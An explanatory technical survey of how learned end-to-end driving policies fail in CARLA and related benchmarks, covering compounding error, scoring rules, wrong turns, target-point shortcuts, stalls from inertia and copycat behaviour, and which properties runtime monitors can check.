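# How learned driving policies fail, and which failures runtime monitors should check

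## How learned driving policies work and how their failures are counted

A learned driving policy is a neural network that maps sensor data and a route signal to a planned trajectory, or directly to steering, throttle and brake. The sensor data come from cameras and often from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The route signal encodes where the car should go, much like directions from a navigation app. Older self-driving software splits the work into modules for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers write many of the rules that join them. A learned policy replaces most of those rules with parameters fitted to examples. This simplifies the design, but engineers cannot find out why the car made a particular turn by reading the code. They therefore find most errors by watching the car drive in a simulator or on the road. They can also attach a runtime monitor, a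 program that checks the system against stated conditions as it runs and raises an alarm when one is violated.

### Learning from an expert

Many of these policies learn by imitation. An expert drives, a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the expert's. In simulation the expert is usually another program with access to facts that no sensor provides. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, used an expert that receives the positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights straight from the simulator. They write the training objective for a policy that outputs controls as

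$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*)\sim D}\,[\,L(a^*, \pi_\theta(x))\,]$$

Here *x* is the state (image, speed and route signal), *a\** is the expert's action in that state, and *D* is the recorded dataset. The policy π with parameters θ outputs an action, and the loss *L* measures how far that action is from the expert's. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over *D*.

The average covers situations that the expert got into, and the objective treats every frame as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. But Wu and colleagues point out that in real driving, past actions shape the states that follow. Suppose a policy holds a heading one degree off at 30 km/h. The car drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres a second, and with 80 centimetres to spare on each side, it leaves its lane in under six seconds. Long before that, the camera shows a view that a well-centred expert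 never recorded. The network's next output is likely to be worse, which takes the car further from the views the network was trained on. Researchers call this compounding error.

One remedy is to add the missing views. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) added a second simulated camera that shifted and rotated at random, and transformed the training labels to match. For one network design, collisions with poles and other fixed objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre. Their simulator places these objects only outside the lanes, so the drop means the car left its lane less often. The overall score also rose from 43 to 49, but it varied by six to eight points between training runs.

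Speed errors can also put a policy in unfamiliar states. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes a car that hits a pedestrian at night. The expert brakes before the pedestrian is visible because the simulator gives it the pedestrian's position. The policy trained to imitate it drives on until the headlights reveal the pedestrian, and by then it is closer and faster than the expert ever was. The training data contain no examples of braking from that distance and speed, which the researchers think is the likely cause of the collision. When they changed the expert to brake later and harder, in front of a clearly visible pedestrian, the trained policies hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same.

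### Outputs, route signals and language models

A policy that outputs a trajectory predicts waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed intervals, such as every half second. A conventional controller then turns the waypoints into commands. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the distance between successive waypoints sets the desired speed, which determines throttle and brake, and the direction between them sets the steering. A policy that outputs controls produces throttle, brake and steering directly. Simple controllers may follow a planned trajectory badly through a large turn, while control policies predict mainly for the current moment and may react late to a sudden obstacle. Wu and colleagues combined both outputs in one network because of these typical weaknesses.

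Waypoints also combine two decisions, where to go and how fast. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, the expert aimed for one of four speeds (29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h), but a network trained on its waypoints produced speeds across the whole range. At a green light that might turn red, for example, the network chose an intermediate speed. Replacing the waypoints with a separate path and a set of speed classes raised vehicle collisions from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre when the network always took the likeliest class, but only to 0.83 when it averaged the classes by confidence, so hedging between speeds had helped avoid collisions. A trajectory is useful to a monitor because it shows a few seconds of intended motion before the car carries it out. A single steering angle reveals much less about which branch of a junction the car will take.

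Route signals come in two forms. A navigation command is a discrete instruction, such as "turn left", with no geometric information. A target point is a map coordinate on the route, given to the policy as its next goal. The public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, supplies both in a list of coordinates, each paired with one of six commands (left, right or straight at an intersection, follow the lane, change lane left, change lane right). CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* warns that "left" and "right" can be ambiguous and suggests checking the coordinates of the next points. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, target points lay about 30 metres apart in the middle of the lane, so a policy that used them relied on an accurate map. Which signal a policy uses strongly affects how often the car takes a wrong turn.

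Some newer policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), build on a language model. They take images and text and output driving actions, sometimes with written reasoning. *SimLingo* (2025), for example, relies on cameras alone and aims to keep its language consistent with its actions. CarLLaVA, an earlier relative, scored 6.9 out of 100 on the hidden test routes of CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, against 5.6 for the policy of Zimmerlin and colleagues. That lead is narrow, and Zimmerlin and colleagues report that identical agents could differ by more than a point between submissions. When a VLA writes out its reasoning, a monitor can compare that reasoning with the planned motion, but it may not describe what actually produced the action.

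### Closed-loop tests and the driving score

The easiest way to test a policy is to replay a recorded drive and measure how far the planned trajectory lies from the one the human driver took. The policy's actions don't change the recording, so a steering error at one moment doesn't affect the next. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bench2Drive* that such open-loop measurements do not fully reflect driving performance. Compounding error is a good reason to agree, because a replay can't reveal it. A closed-loop test can, because the policy's actions determine what it sees next.

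Researchers usually run closed-loop tests of complete policies in the CARLA simulator. In its leaderboard tests, the policy drives a car along fixed routes through simulated towns and faces staged scenarios, such as a parked car's door opening, roadworks blocking the lane, or an oncoming vehicle running a red light. The 20 validation routes for Leaderboard 2.0 average 12.39 kilometres and have around 100 scenarios each.

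Each route gets three numbers. Route completion *R* is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers. The infraction penalty *P* starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate. The driving score, CARLA's main metric, is their product, *R* × *P*, with a maximum of 100. The current version 2.1 computes the penalty as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where *n* is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c* is the coefficient for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* used a different rule, which matters for reading older results. They multiplied *P* by a fixed factor at every infraction.

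| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |
| Exceeding a scenario's four-minute limit | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |
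| Driving much slower than traffic | 0.70 at worst (2.0 only) | 0.40 at worst |

Suppose a car covers 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Under version 2.1, the penalty is 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476, and the driving score is 80 × 0.476 = 38.1. Under the old rule, the penalty is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the score is 33.6. A second vehicle collision would lower the scores to 28.6 and 20.2, respectively. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score in any version.

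Under the old rule, a policy could raise its expected score on a long route by stopping early. If infractions multiply the penalty by a factor *I* for every kilometre, the expected score after a fraction *x* of a route *L* kilometres long is roughly 100 · *x* · *I*^(*xL*), which peaks at *x* = −1 / (*L* ln *I*). Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated *I* = 0.43 for their own policy on routes of about 10.3 kilometres. The best fraction was then 0.115, so the policy would maximise its expected score by stopping permanently after 1.18 kilometres. When they tried early stopping on validation routes in a town withheld from training, route completion fell from 50.2% to 10.9%, but the driving score rose from 1.08 to 3.73.

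CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to remove this incentive, and advises against comparing 2.1 results with 2.0 results. If we again assume that infractions occur at a steady rate, the new score keeps rising with distance, though by less and less. Unfinished distance still lowers the score, so a policy that pushes past an obstacle can outscore one that waits behind it.

A single driving score also doesn't show how a policy fails, which an engineer needs to know when choosing what to monitor. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners under the 2.1 rules. Two of them scored almost the same on individual scenarios, 30.4 and 29.8. The first tracked its waypoints closely but often broke traffic rules, completing 68.5% of the distance with a penalty of 0.46. The second completed 54.9% with a penalty of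 0.53.

### Events that end a route

Some failures carry no coefficient. They end the route, and the car loses whatever distance remained. CARLA defines the three that matter most here as follows, and the definitions are the same in all three versions:

- Route deviation: the agent is more than 30 metres from the assigned route.
- Agent blocked: the agent takes no actions for 180 simulation seconds.
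- Route timeout: the simulation of the route takes too long to finish.

The last definition doesn't specify a number of seconds. According to the change log for ScenarioRunner, the software that stages CARLA's scenarios, since version 0.9.15 the time allowed has depended partly on the distance driven.

None of these categories matches a driving failure exactly. The deviation count catches most wrong turns, because a car that takes the wrong branch of a right-angled junction at 29 km/h is 30 metres off its route within about four seconds. It also catches a car that drives off the road into a field. A cut turn, in which the car takes the correct branch but leaves its lane or the road while turning, rarely takes the car 30 metres off its route, so it is counted under collisions or driving outside the route's lanes, if at all. "Agent blocked" is an even less exact measure of stalls, meaning cars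 that remain stopped, or nearly so, when nothing in the scene requires it. It can include a car stuck against a wall after a crash, but it leaves out one that sits at a green light for two minutes and then drives off.

The leaderboard reports these events per kilometre, alongside collisions and red-light violations. A deviation or blockage ends the route, so it can happen only once per route, while a car can hit several vehicles. Comparing the raw rates therefore understates how serious deviations and blockages are.

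### Properties that a monitor can check

A simulator can wait three minutes before it declares a car blocked, but a runtime monitor on the road has to raise an alarm early enough for a person or another controller to act. The monitor reads a stream of measurements (speed, position, the state of the next traffic light) and evaluates properties, which are conditions on behaviour over time that are precise enough for a program to check. A simple example is the *unplanned standing checker* in Foretellix's commercial test tool. It treats a vehicle as standing below a default threshold of 1 km/h and issues a warning unless a listed condition justifies the stop.

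Temporal logic is a standard notation for such properties. It extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators that refer to time, and three of these can express many driving properties.

"Always *p*" holds if *p* is true now and at every later moment. An example is "always, the gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds two metres".

"Eventually within *T*, *p*" holds if *p* is true at some moment in the next *T* seconds. For example, a rule might require a car at a light that has just turned green to exceed 1 km/h within 10 seconds.

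"*p* until *q*" holds if *q* becomes true at some point and *p* is true at every moment before that. An example is "the car stays behind the stop line until the light is green." Strictly, this requires the light to turn green, which the car doesn't control, so engineers often use a weaker version without that requirement.

The operators can be nested. For example, the rule "always, if the light is green and the lane ahead is clear, then the car moves within 10 seconds" sets a new 10-second deadline at every moment when the light is green and the lane is clear.

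Without the deadline, the monitor could never raise an alarm. A monitor has only the record so far, and it can report a violation only if no possible future would satisfy the property. No finite record can disprove "the car eventually moves", because a car that has stood at a green light for an hour might still move in the next second. Logicians call this a liveness property because every finite record has some continuation that satisfies it. A tester can declare the property false when a simulated route ends, since no more record will come, but a car in traffic has no such end point.

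"The car moves within *T* seconds" is a safety property in the logician's sense, which means that every violation shows up at some finite moment, whether or not anyone is in danger. Once *T* seconds have passed without movement, nothing the car does later can repair the violation. "The gap always exceeds two metres" is also a safety property, because a gap of a metre and a half at any moment violates it. A property that requires movement within a fixed time is a bounded progress property.

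If a light turns green at second 0 and the car sits until second 14, a monitor with a 10-second limit raises an alarm at second 10. A monitor for "eventually moves" gives no verdict until second 14, when it reports that the property is satisfied. CARLA's blocked rule is close to a bounded progress property with *T* set to 180 seconds. A limit suited to real traffic would have to be far shorter, but it would then cause false alarms when the car waits for a pedestrian whom the property doesn't account for.

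## Wrong turns and errors made while turning

If a route prescribes a left turn at a crossroads and the car ends up somewhere else, it may have made a wrong turn, for example by driving straight on, or it may have cut the corner. It may also have made a tracking error, in which the network plans a good left turn but the controller that converts the plan into steering doesn't follow it.

CARLA's counts don't separate tracking errors from cut turns, but an engineer who can see the planned trajectory can tell all three failures apart:

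| Failure | Planned trajectory | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | Leads into the wrong branch, often smoothly and within a lane | Plan against route |
| Cut turn | Leads to the right branch, but across a corner or the opposing lane | Plan against lane and road edges |
| Tracking error | Stays in the lane through the whole turn | Plan against the car's actual motion |

A policy that outputs only steering, throttle and brake gives a monitor no plan to compare with the car's actual path, so the monitor cannot distinguish a cut turn from a tracking error.

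### Navigation commands and target points

Early imitation policies in CARLA received their route as navigation commands. Later ones used target points instead, and their route completion rose sharply. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues measured how much of that rise came from the switch. They trained two versions of TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, giving one the next target point and the other a navigation command. They trained each version three times and ran each trained model three times on 16 routes in two towns withheld from training. They also trained a command version with shifted and rotated camera views, which teach a policy to recover from drift.

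| Route signal | Shifted views | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 0.00 |

The driving scores overlap within the variation between training runs, but the deviation rates don't. The routes were about 1.5 kilometres long, so a car that completed 56% of one drove roughly 840 metres. At 0.86 deviations per kilometre, that is about 0.7 deviations per route. Since a deviation ends the route, about seven in ten routes ended that way.

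If most of these deviations had started with the car drifting off its route, training on shifted views should have reduced them. It didn't, which suggests that many were wrong turns instead. This evidence is weak, because the shifted views may not have taught the policy enough about how to recover from drift.

A command leaves room for error because the network has to find the right opening in the image, judge when to start turning, and aim for a lane that may not be visible yet. If it picks the wrong street, a later command such as "follow the lane" fits that street just as well as the right one. A target point reveals the mistake because it now lies off to the side or behind the car.

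Results from complete systems agree with this. On Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes, World on Rails, the best publicly available policy that used commands, deviated from the route 0.88 times per kilometre, while the policies that used target points deviated between 0 and 0.08 times. These systems differ in many ways besides the route signal, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. LAV plans first from a command and then refines the plan with a target point. Its developers reported that the refinement raised route completion by 50 points, and Jaeger and colleagues think the target point was the main reason.

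### How the target-point shortcut works

A target point indicates which branch to take and also marks the centre of the lane. In the training data the expert always drives through it, so a network can reduce its training error by learning to steer towards the point, whatever the camera shows. Jaeger and colleagues call this the target-point shortcut. It makes little difference in familiar scenes, where steering towards the point usually also means following the road. It matters when the car has drifted into a position that the training data don't cover, because the image is then a poor guide but the point still gives a clear signal.

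If a car has drifted one metre to the left of its lane's centre and the next target point is ten metres ahead, a straight line to the point runs about six degrees to the right. By following this line, the car returns to the centre by the time it reaches the point, and the camera again shows a view like those in the training data. The accumulated steering error therefore returns to roughly zero at every target point, which is how policies trained without any shifted views avoided compounding errors.

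Suppose a right-angled turn lies between the car and the point. The correct path runs 20 metres forward to the junction and then 20 metres along the street on the right. The straight line to the point leaves this path at once, at 45 degrees, and crosses the corner of the block. In a left turn, the mirrored line crosses the opposing lane first. A real network rarely follows the line exactly, but even a plan that tilts partway towards the point can leave the lane. The straight line is never more than about 14 metres from the correct path, so it doesn't count as a deviation under CARLA's 30-metre rule.

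Jaeger and colleagues observed both effects. When they forced cars out of their lanes, the waypoints planned by TransFuser and LAV bent towards the nearest target point. At night in a town withheld from training, TransFuser and the policy of Wu and colleagues planned waypoints that tilted towards a distant target point instead of following the street, and both cars drove into the opposing lane.

TransFuser also outputs a top-down map of the surrounding road, and in the night-time example that map was quite accurate. The network had detected the street, but its plan didn't use that information. Jaeger and colleagues suspected global average pooling, which averages the features from all parts of the scene into a single list of numbers and so retains little about where the road bends. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the scene as a grid of 64 cells and lets the planner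 use each cell separately. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and route completion rose from 84% to 93%. Training with shifted views then cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre, as the previous section described.

Because of the shortcut, an inaccurate map can also cause steering errors. On a real road, if a car has drifted slightly, an error of one lane's width in the map or in the car's estimated position could pull it into the neighbouring lane.

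### The shortcut in newer policies

The transformer decoder did not remove the shortcut. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, started from TransFuser v5, a descendant of Jaeger and colleagues' network that already had the decoder. They first retrained it on data from a new expert, which no longer reacted to hazards outside the policy's view. Two failures still stood out, and they occurred even in clear weather with little traffic:

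- When the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces.
- When the point lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic around it. It did the same when the point lay inside an obstacle.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the expert having more information about the route than the learner. The expert plans a dense route over the lane map before it drives, while the learner receives only a single point. If that point is 30 metres ahead in the left lane, the expert's route specifies exactly where to change lanes. The point alone doesn't indicate whether the learner should move over now or after the next car has passed, and the easiest guess is to head straight for it.

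The other cause they identify is where the target point enters the network. In TransFuser v5, a decoder with six layers of 256 dimensions first combines information from the whole scene. A recurrent network with only 64 internal units then refines the path, using the target point as its starting state. This smaller network retains little of the scene information, so the point has the most influence on the path. The point affects the steering but not the predicted speed, so a car that is off its route can swing towards the point at a speed that doesn't suit the manoeuvre.

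Nguyen and colleagues removed the recurrent stage and fed the target point into the decoder alongside the scene. They then supplied the previous, current and next target points instead of just one. They tested three trained models per version on Longest6 v2, with routes of about two kilometres, and on Bench2Drive, with routes of about 150 metres.

| Version | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
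|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 with the new expert's data | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Recurrent stage removed, point fed into the decoder | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Moving the point improved results on both benchmarks. It mainly reduced the broken paths, but it also made the policy less sensitive to the point's exact position. The gain from using three points is convincing on Bench2Drive, but on long routes it is only 1.4, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. Zimmerlin and colleagues had little success with denser route signals in earlier work, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more route information helps only if it enters the network early enough.

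After these changes, most infractions became rarer, but route deviations increased because the car no longer steered back towards a target point after leaving its route. The zero in Jaeger and colleagues' experiment was therefore partly due to this steering back. A policy that does it less has to interpret the junction correctly to stay on its route. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between their best policy and its expert to the limits of imitation, including compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route.

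### Plans that the controller does not follow

A good plan still needs a controller that can carry it out. Many research systems use a PID controller, which sets the steering from the current heading error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It is simple and works well on gentle curves. In a sharp turn, the desired heading changes quickly, and a controller that responds to errors tends to lag.

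Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a control-only model and a trajectory-only model with PID controllers. The two models differed only in their output and the matching training loss. The team counted infractions per kilometre and recorded what share of each type occurred while the car was turning.

| Infraction | Control-only, per km | Share in turns | Trajectory-only, per km | Share in turns |
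|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 1.25 | 50.9% | 0.85 | 38.7% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.23 | 10.0% | 0.77 | 64.2% |
| Driving off the road | 0.59 | 46.2% | 0.74 | 62.9% |
| Agent blocked | 0.41 | 50.0% | 0.77 | 64.2% |

Multiplying each rate by the share that occurred in turns shows that the two models differ mainly in turns. Outside turns, the control-only model hit fixed objects 0.21 times per kilometre driven and the trajectory-only model 0.28 times. In turns, the rates were 0.02 and 0.49. The difference in turns was smaller for driving off the road, where the control-only model's rate was 0.27 and the trajectory-only model's was 0.47, compared with 0.32 and 0.27 outside turns. The control-only model's share of exactly 10% for fixed objects may rest on very few collisions, so the size of that difference is less certain than its direction.

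The trajectory-only model has the same figures for blockages as for collisions with fixed objects. This may be because cars hit a pole in mid-turn and stayed there, or it may be a coincidence.

Wu and colleagues say that poor tracking by simple PID controllers "probably" caused the trouble in turns. The table is consistent with that explanation, but a bad plan would produce the same collisions. Wu and colleagues' trajectory-only model also received target coordinates, and in Jaeger and colleagues' night-time example, the combined system's planned waypoints already led into the opposing lane, so even a perfect controller would have driven there. Settling the question would require recording the plan in each failed turn and checking whether it stayed in the lane.

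Another experiment in the same paper also does not establish the cause. Wu and colleagues' combined network had a driving score of 46 when it drove on its control output alone, and 57 when they gave the controls 70% of the weight in turns and the trajectory 70% elsewhere. Equal weights and reversed weights gave comparable results. If tracking in turns were the main problem, reversing the weights should have lowered the score. Wu and colleagues point out that turns make up a small part of driving, which may hide the effect.

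A stopped car can steer badly because its waypoints collapse into one point and give the controller no direction. The separate path from Jaeger and colleagues avoids this because its points lie at fixed distances instead of fixed times. With that path and the averaged speed classes, collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.10 to 0.02 per kilometre. TransFuser v5 also predicts path and speed separately.

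Learned policies still had trouble with sharp turns in 2025, when Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive on four sets of CARLA routes (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*). All four policies hit fixed objects and left the road mainly on sharp turns, where they failed to stay in their lane. Three of them plan a trajectory for a PID controller to follow, but MILE outputs controls directly, so errors in tracking a planned trajectory can't explain every case.

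### LMDrive's route changes

LMDrive, a VLA built on LLaVA (a language model that also accepts images), turned right at a junction with traffic lights where its route went straight on. Li and colleagues tested it by starting the car at or just before the junction, with few other vehicles present. When the car started at 4 m/s, it turned right in all 75 runs. These runs covered 15 positions of a stationary vehicle beyond the junction, with five runs for each position.

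When the car started from a standstill, Li and colleagues recorded no route changes at this junction, although the car blocked it or failed to clear it in time. The two set-ups used the same route but differed in starting speed and, by about two metres, in starting position. The researchers then removed the other vehicles and kept the light red. The car ran the red light from both starting speeds, and when it started at 4 m/s it again turned right. Other traffic therefore can't have caused the turn, and the car's own state seems to have influenced the choice of branch more than the route did.

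At a junction with a yield sign, too, LMDrive often turned right from a standstill when its route went straight on. In some runs the car then drove off the road onto the sidewalk, so a wrong turn and leaving the road can be part of the same failure. LMDrive also failed to change lanes when its route required it, even with no other vehicle on the road.

The longer CARLA routes show that the problem isn't limited to these set-ups:

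| Route set | Routes | Route changes: LMDrive | InterFuser | MILE | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest6 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NEAT | 42 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LangAuto | 32 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deviations from the planned route ended 61 of LMDrive's 120 routes, compared with four of 360 for the other three policies combined. In some of those 61, the car may have left the road, since LMDrive often left its lane in turns. On Longest6, LMDrive completed 24% of the distance, while InterFuser completed 80%.

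Li and colleagues had earlier put four modular autopilots, including Apollo and Autoware, through the same junction tests. Those autopilots also crashed and broke traffic rules, but route changes appeared only among the learned policies. This may be because a modular system plans its path from an explicit route on a map, so it would choose the wrong branch only if the map, the localization or the planner were faulty. LMDrive is only one VLA, so its results don't show that policies built on language models generally ignore their routes.

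### Instruction following in recent planners

Other recent work suggests that weak route following isn't unique to LMDrive. In a common design, the planner receives the command as a short list of numbers, alongside the car's speed and other measurements. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that planners built this way can't respond properly when the command changes. It also argues that visualizing how a command shifts the network's attention doesn't show that the command controls the trajectory.

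Imitation learning may explain the weakness. Each recorded frame comes with one command and one trajectory, and the scene often reveals the manoeuvre. For example, a car in a left-turn lane with its wheels already turned is going to turn left. A network can fit many such frames while hardly using the command. Changing the command from "left" to "straight" while keeping the scene fixed tests for this. If the plan barely changes, the policy has been relying on the scene instead of the command. A monitor that compares the planned direction with the command could catch a mismatch before the car enters the junction.

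*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a related problem on Bench2Drive. Policies that rely on commands lose track of their target while planning, and errors that accumulate in closed-loop driving make this worse. The researchers give their system a navigation path and add substantial noise to it so that the network can't treat it as an exact lane centre. The noise addresses the dependence on a perfect map that target points can create. The system's driving score was 46.6% higher than that of UniAD-Base, an earlier planner, and its success rate was 119.4% higher. The two systems differ in many ways, so these gains can't all be attributed to the route signal.

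A success rate also doesn't show which instructions a policy disobeys. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, the Navigation Compliance Rate. The benchmark samples a feasible command at a point on the road and builds a stretch of route that carries it out. Each instruction takes effect at a set distance along the route and stays active until the next one begins. The compliance rate is the share of instructions of each type that pass a check.

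Measuring compliance separately for each type of instruction is important because most driving consists of following the road. A policy that obeyed all of 90 instructions to follow the road but only five of ten instructions to turn left would have an overall compliance of 95% while missing half its left turns.

Models that score well on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, also fail at turns. NAVSIM gives a model one recorded frame and scores its plan for the next four seconds. Its second version also scores a plan made from images rendered near where the recorded car was four seconds later. A model can do well on both plans without completing a turn. *LaWanle* (2026) tested a wide range of leading models in newer closed-loop benchmarks, such as Odyssey, which reconstruct scenes from real recordings and let a model drive for 20 to 100 seconds. The models could not reliably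 complete a basic turn, although the best NAVSIM scores approach or exceed the human driver's.

Overall benchmark scores may barely reveal the problem. *LaWanle* reports that only 10–16% of failed episodes ended at a turn, and that those episodes accounted for 8–12% of the lost score. An engineer who ranked failures by lost points would put turns well down the list, even for a model that turns unreliably.

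## Stalls and needless stops

A car that picks the right branch and stays in its lane can still fail by staying stopped at a green light. A monitor can distinguish two kinds of stall by checking the policy's output as well as the car's speed, which is zero in both. In a stall without throttle, the policy outputs zero throttle or plans waypoints that all lie at the car's current position. In a stall with throttle, the policy commands motion but the car doesn't move, usually because a pole, a kerb or another vehicle is blocking it.

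| | Stall without throttle | Stall with throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Throttle or planned speed | Zero | Above zero |
| Usual causes | A learned habit of staying stopped, excessive caution, two cars waiting for each other | A car wedged against an object or stuck off the road |
| Effect of more throttle | Often restarts the car | None, or further damage |

CARLA's blocked count combines both kinds, as does a monitor that checks only whether the car exceeds 1 km/h within 10 seconds of the road becoming clear. If the monitor instead checks whether the policy applies throttle within 10 seconds, a car pushing against a pole passes indefinitely.

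### The inertia problem

The best-known stall in which the policy applies no throttle arises because stopped cars in the training data usually stay stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and output steering, throttle and brake.

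If the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer records ten frames a second, 300 frames have zero speed and the brake on. When the light turns green, the expert presses the throttle and the car is rolling within half a second, so only about five frames have zero speed and the throttle on. A network that ignores the image and predicts "stay" whenever the speed is zero is right in 98% of the stationary frames. The traffic light would predict the correct action in all of them, but it is a small patch of the image, while the network receives the speed as a single clean number.

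Once the policy drives, this shortcut sustains itself, because the policy applies no throttle at low speed and the car stays slow. A car can get caught in this loop after stopping at a red light or after slowing almost to a halt for a pedestrian.

The training loss can make the problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues penalized the absolute difference between the network's output and the expert's action. For a group of frames that the network can't tell apart, the median action minimizes this loss. If 98% of the frames have zero throttle, the median is exactly zero. With a squared-error loss, the best output would be the average, about 2% of the throttle the expert applies in the remaining frames, which probably wouldn't move the car either.

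Codevilla and colleagues used NoCrash, their CARLA benchmark, to measure the effect. It has 25 drives each in an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. A drive fails if the car has a serious collision or runs out of time. They attributed a failure to inertia when the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out, without trying to use the throttle. The throttle condition excludes cars wedged against objects.

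Researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of drives failed because of inertia, where the car stops and doesn't start again. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the same kind of waiting, which strengthens the correlation between being stopped and staying stopped. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours did best. All the data came from one simulated town, so performance might not decline in the same way with more varied data.

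The random seed used in training can also affect how often a policy stops needlessly. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their seed. One hit other vehicles more often. The other completed more drives, but it also ran out of time more often and tended to stop when there was no threat.

### Causal confusion and copied actions

Inputs other than measured speed can also reveal what the expert was already doing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the expert brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the indicator is on, although the indicator is an effect of braking. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the indicator is still off.

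This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives "the latching problem" as another name. The name suits stalls because braking keeps the indicator lit, and the policy responds to the lit indicator by continuing to brake.

The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The experiment compared two policies with the same architecture, one of which also received the car's past positions.

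| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information imitated recorded driving more accurately but performed worse when it drove. The policies' spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, and none of the measures counts stalls. The experiment is therefore evidence that history can mislead a driving policy, but it doesn't show how often a misled policy stalls.

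*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) attributed the failure more specifically to policies copying the expert's previous action. If a recording shows the expert braking at a red light for 300 frames and then accelerating for 300, a "copycat" policy that repeats the expert's last action makes only one wrong prediction, when the light turns green. When the same policy drives, it repeats its own last action, so a car that starts with the brake on never releases it.

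According to Wen and colleagues, copying becomes likely when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the input. Two consecutive camera frames meet the second condition, since an unchanged view indicates that the car was stationary. Removing the speed reading therefore doesn't remove the shortcut if the network still receives several frames.

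They trained imitators for six simulated robots on pairs of consecutive observations, then trained a small separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. An imitator that copies its past actions should be easier to predict than its expert, and all six were. The error in predicting the imitator was an eighth of the expert's for a one-legged hopper and about a thirty-ninth for a humanoid. Across the tasks, imitators that were much more predictable than their experts also earned less reward.

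Predictability alone is weak evidence of copying, because a network that smooths out an expert's irregular movements would also be easier to predict. The failures are stronger evidence. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent. Some running robots never moved from their starting position, much like a car that stays put when the light turns green.

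### Doubt about the right speed

A policy may also stop because its speed prediction is uncertain. Jaeger and colleagues observed speed averaging, which makes a car drive slowly when the prediction is uncertain. If a network gives equal weight to 29 km/h and to stopping, the average is 14.5 km/h. With 90% of the weight on stopping, the average is still 2.9 km/h.

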